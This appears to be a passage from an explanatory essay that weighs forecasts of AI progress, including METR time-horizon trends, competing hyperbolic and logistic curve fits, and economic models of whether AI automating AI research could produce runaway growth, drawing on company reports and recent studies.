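Some forecasters expect the doubling time to keep falling. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, allowed for growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the next takes 3.6, then 3.24, and the total for infinitely many doublings is

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

This is a stepwise hyperbola and corresponds to r = 1.15 in the power law. If the first doubling had begun in February 2026, the horizon would become infinite in June 2029.

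The early part of this curve is hard to tell from an exponential. After a year, the horizon would be 10.4 times its starting level, compared with eight times if every doubling took four months. That difference is smaller than METR's usual uncertainty of a factor of two. After two years, the factors would be about 416 and 64. A good test could distinguish these, but METR would need tasks that take people months.

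The fall in doubling times from 196 to 89 days seems to support the accelerating curve, but it could equally come from a single change of speed when reasoning models appeared, with steady growth before and after. The ECI favours the single change, because it has followed a straight line since September 2024 and continued acceleration should have bent that line upwards. METR's later results do not distinguish between the two explanations. If the time horizon had doubled every 89 days from Opus 4.6 onwards, it would have reached about 36 hours by late June 2026, which lies between two of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

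#### Curves that level off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the same data support a slowdown. They fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon METR had estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025. They estimated that the curve reached its inflexion point, where it stops getting steeper, on 6 June 2025.

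Their logistic curve has a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes in predicting the horizons, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the logistic curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. An error of five minutes is small relative to GPT-5's horizon but larger than GPT-4's horizon on the new tasks. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

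A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflexion point, which here is 6 June 2025. The leading models released just before and after that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on the old tasks, so the implied ceiling is roughly three and a half hours. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on those tasks at 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, although with a wide margin of error. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours on the new tasks, so the data contradicted the curve almost as soon as it appeared.

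Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. They proved that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflexion points grows roughly exponentially at first, then more and more slowly until the last curve levels off. This is Kurzweil's chain of technologies, except that each new technology adds to the old ones instead of replacing them. It has the same weakness, because growth continues only if someone finds another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

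In Ge and colleagues' fit, the basic models passed their inflexion point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's seven-month doubling until about July 2026 and then flattens. Both that forecast and the seven-month doubling were too low for early 2026. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives about three and a half hours in February, and the change of tasks explains only part of the gap between that and 12 hours. But the flattening, which is the model's main prediction, comes after METR's last reliable measurement and is still untested. They present the model as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

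#### A forecast from a narrower test

Forecasts can also be too cautious. *Think Fast*, a study of how well models perform without writing out their reasoning, used data up to April 2026 to predict that their time horizon on such tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* then tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and got a result in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes, which was made from mathematics alone. On these figures, Astra reached the 30-minute horizon several years earlier than predicted.

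The tests behind this estimate include few long tasks, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37, so the exact figure is doubtful. One model ahead of a trend may also reflect a one-time jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Even so, a trend fitted to seven years of data was badly wrong within months, and in the opposite direction from the logistic curve.

Longer forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. More than 20 researchers wrote in a September 2026 paper, reported by the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, that tentative extrapolations point to AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. From 12 hours in February 2026, task length would reach 500 hours, or about three months of work, in mid-2027 if it doubled every 89 days and at the end of 2028 if it doubled every 196 days. Both dates refer to a 50% success rate on tasks like METR's, which are simpler to specify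 than most research.

### What an infinite time horizon would mean

If METR's series reached a vertical asymptote, the time horizon would become infinite. As Ord points out, this would mean only that a system could complete tasks of the kind METR uses with perfect reliability, however long they were. The system would not be infinitely capable, and might still be bad at creative work, learning from a few examples, or continuing to learn on the job. Another system could still be much better, by solving harder problems or using far less computing power.

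Such an asymptote could have an ordinary cause, such as a steady fall in a system's error rate. In a simple model, a system with a 5% chance of making a task-ruining mistake in each hour of human-equivalent work completes half of all tasks that take 14 hours. If the error rate falls by one percentage point a year, the horizon grows as follows.

| Year | Errors per hour of work | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
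| 0 | 5% | 14 hours |
| 1 | 4% | 17 hours |
| 2 | 3% | 23 hours |
| 3 | 2% | 35 hours |
| 4 | 1% | 69 hours |
| 5 | 0% | infinite |

The horizon is proportional to 1/(5 − t), a hyperbola, even though the error rate falls in a straight line. Real error rates would probably never reach zero, in which case the horizon would stay finite.

An infinite horizon also would not create the kind of feedback that Ord's theorem requires. The horizon measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, not how quickly AI completes them, so the generation time need not fall as the horizon grows. Anyone forecasting a runaway in AI research therefore has to look at the research itself.

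### When AI does AI research

Economists model this case with Jones's equation. Ord follows earlier work by Davidson and colleagues and lets A stand for the efficiency of AI software. If C is the computing power available for running AI researchers, doubling their efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research:

L = CA

With fixed computing power, the number of researchers, L, is then proportional to A, and Jones's equation becomes the power law with r = 1 + λ − β. An asymptote requires λ, the benefit of additional researchers, to exceed β, the rate at which discoveries get harder. The earlier values for the whole economy, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, do not meet this condition, but the values for software might.

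Past progress gives some information about the ratio λ/β. In Jones's equation, when research effort grows at a steady rate, technology grows λ/β times as fast. For example, if effort grew by 40% a year and efficiency by 48%, the ratio would be 1.2. Eth and Davidson, and Davidson and Houlden, call this ratio r. An r above 1 means the same thing as an exponent above 1 here, but r and the exponent are different numbers. Davidson and Houlden used ratios from 0.4 to 3.6 in their forecast, with a median of 1.2.

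The consequences differ greatly across that range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which corresponds to continuous growth in training efficiency of about 94% a year. The table starts at that rate, keeps computing power fixed and sets λ to 0.6.

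| Ratio λ/β | β | r | Vertical asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 | none |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | after 10.7 years |
| 3.6 | 0.17 | 1.43 | after 2.5 years |

These dates assume that AI at first does only as much research as people did before. If it did ten times as much, progress would start four times as fast, and one asymptote would come after about 2.7 years and the other after about 7 months. With the lowest ratio, the same tenfold increase would give a burst of progress that soon slowed. The median estimate is so close to the threshold that a modest error in either λ or β could remove the asymptote.

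Software efficiency also differs from intelligence. Ord observes that the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and some problems might not be solvable with more of the same labour. But AI researchers could also make AI smarter, so in that respect the model understates what they could do.

#### Computing power and experiments

The main objection is that AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. A thousand times as many researchers would have a thousand times as many ideas, but they could not run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. If ideas and experiments are poor substitutes, each extra researcher adds less, so λ falls as AI labour grows, and even a ratio that starts at 3.6 could drop below 1.

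Cunningham and colleagues list other inputs that could run short. AI might lack judgement about which questions are worth asking, in which case human researchers would still limit the pace. Good training data may be scarce. Past improvements in software have also depended on increasing amounts of computing, and the supply of electricity and capital could limit that growth.

More efficient software eases part of the problem by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. Researchers can also test many ideas on small models. But some improvements appear only in large models, and experiments at the scale of the newest ones still need a lot of computing power as those models grow. In a 2025 study of four leading AI companies, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power. They found that the two were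 good substitutes under one set of assumptions but strong complements under another, which allowed for experiments at the largest scale. The data do not yet show which set of assumptions is right, and much of the disagreement over an intelligence explosion depends on the answer.

Experiments also take time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates three quantities that a single exponent combines: how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, after losses along the way; how much harder improvements become near the frontier; and the generation time. Together they determine whether feedback grows or dies out, and how quickly this becomes apparent.

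### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies report that their own systems do a fast-growing share of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

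OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days while people set the priorities. People had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security.

A large share of the work does not imply a large acceleration. If AI did a share s of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of

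1 / (1 − s)

With s at 26%, the factor is 1.35. Doubling the pace requires AI to take on half of all research time, and a tenfold acceleration requires 90%. For code, the effect depends on how much time programming used to take. If it took 30% of a researcher's week, code that took no time to write would speed up research by a factor of at most 1.43. Anthropic's finding in September that AI had not caused a sustained twofold acceleration is therefore compatible with its figures on automation.

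The finding is a poor guide to later years because, as with Nordhaus's two pilots, most of the acceleration comes when the last few tasks disappear. However, the remaining work includes training runs and experiments, which AI cannot do instantly, and this limits s.

People who use these tools can also misjudge whether the tools speed them up or slow them down. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence of how useful they are now.

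#### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as growth that gets faster even if computing power and the number of human researchers stay fixed. In their basic model, better software helps to produce further improvements along two paths, and each path has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. One path runs directly from existing software to new improvements. The other runs from software to the abilities of AI, and from those abilities to new improvements, so its strength is the product of two elasticities. Acceleration sustains itself when

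direct path + (software to ability × ability to improvements) > 1

In the simplified model where L = CA, the direct path is 1 − β and the second path is λ × 1, so the condition is equivalent to r > 1.

They measured AI ability with the ECI and calculated that each additional point must raise research productivity by at least 15% to offset the increasing difficulty of further improvements. They estimated the actual increase at about 9% per point, based on the gains engineers have reported since coding agents came into use. At the current pace of 14 points a year, research productivity would multiply by 3.3 over a year at 9% per point, and by seven at 15%.

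The estimate suggests that AI research has some feedback but still needs more computing power and people to maintain its pace. Cunningham and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and both numbers are very uncertain. If engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, the true figure is below 9%. But the effect has grown recently, and the average since coding agents appeared may understate what the newest systems contribute. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that the effect will pass the threshold soon.

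The ECI trend provides a rough check on AI's contribution to research without relying on people's opinions of their own productivity. If AI had greatly accelerated research, ECI scores should have risen faster as companies gave it more of the work, but they have risen at a steady rate since September 2024. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, because AI's help might have offset rising difficulty that would otherwise have slowed progress, and because better research takes time to reach a finished model.

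Passing the 15% threshold would not establish a vertical asymptote. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time, and stress that the elasticities can fall as AI improves. Research could accelerate for a few years and then slow for lack of chips or data.

The acceleration might also stay limited to a narrow range of tasks. AI systems are particularly good at optimising a program against a score, and much AI research consists of that. They could therefore become far better at raising AI benchmark scores without improving as much at running a company or treating a patient. Ord makes the related point that much recent progress has come from training on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. The wider forecast about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics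 depends on progress in the broader abilities.

AI companies could reduce much of this uncertainty by publishing data they already have or could easily collect. Cunningham and colleagues mainly ask for data on how quickly software efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. This last figure would measure the feedback more directly than the share of code AI writes, because a model can write most of a program even when the idea behind it came from a person.
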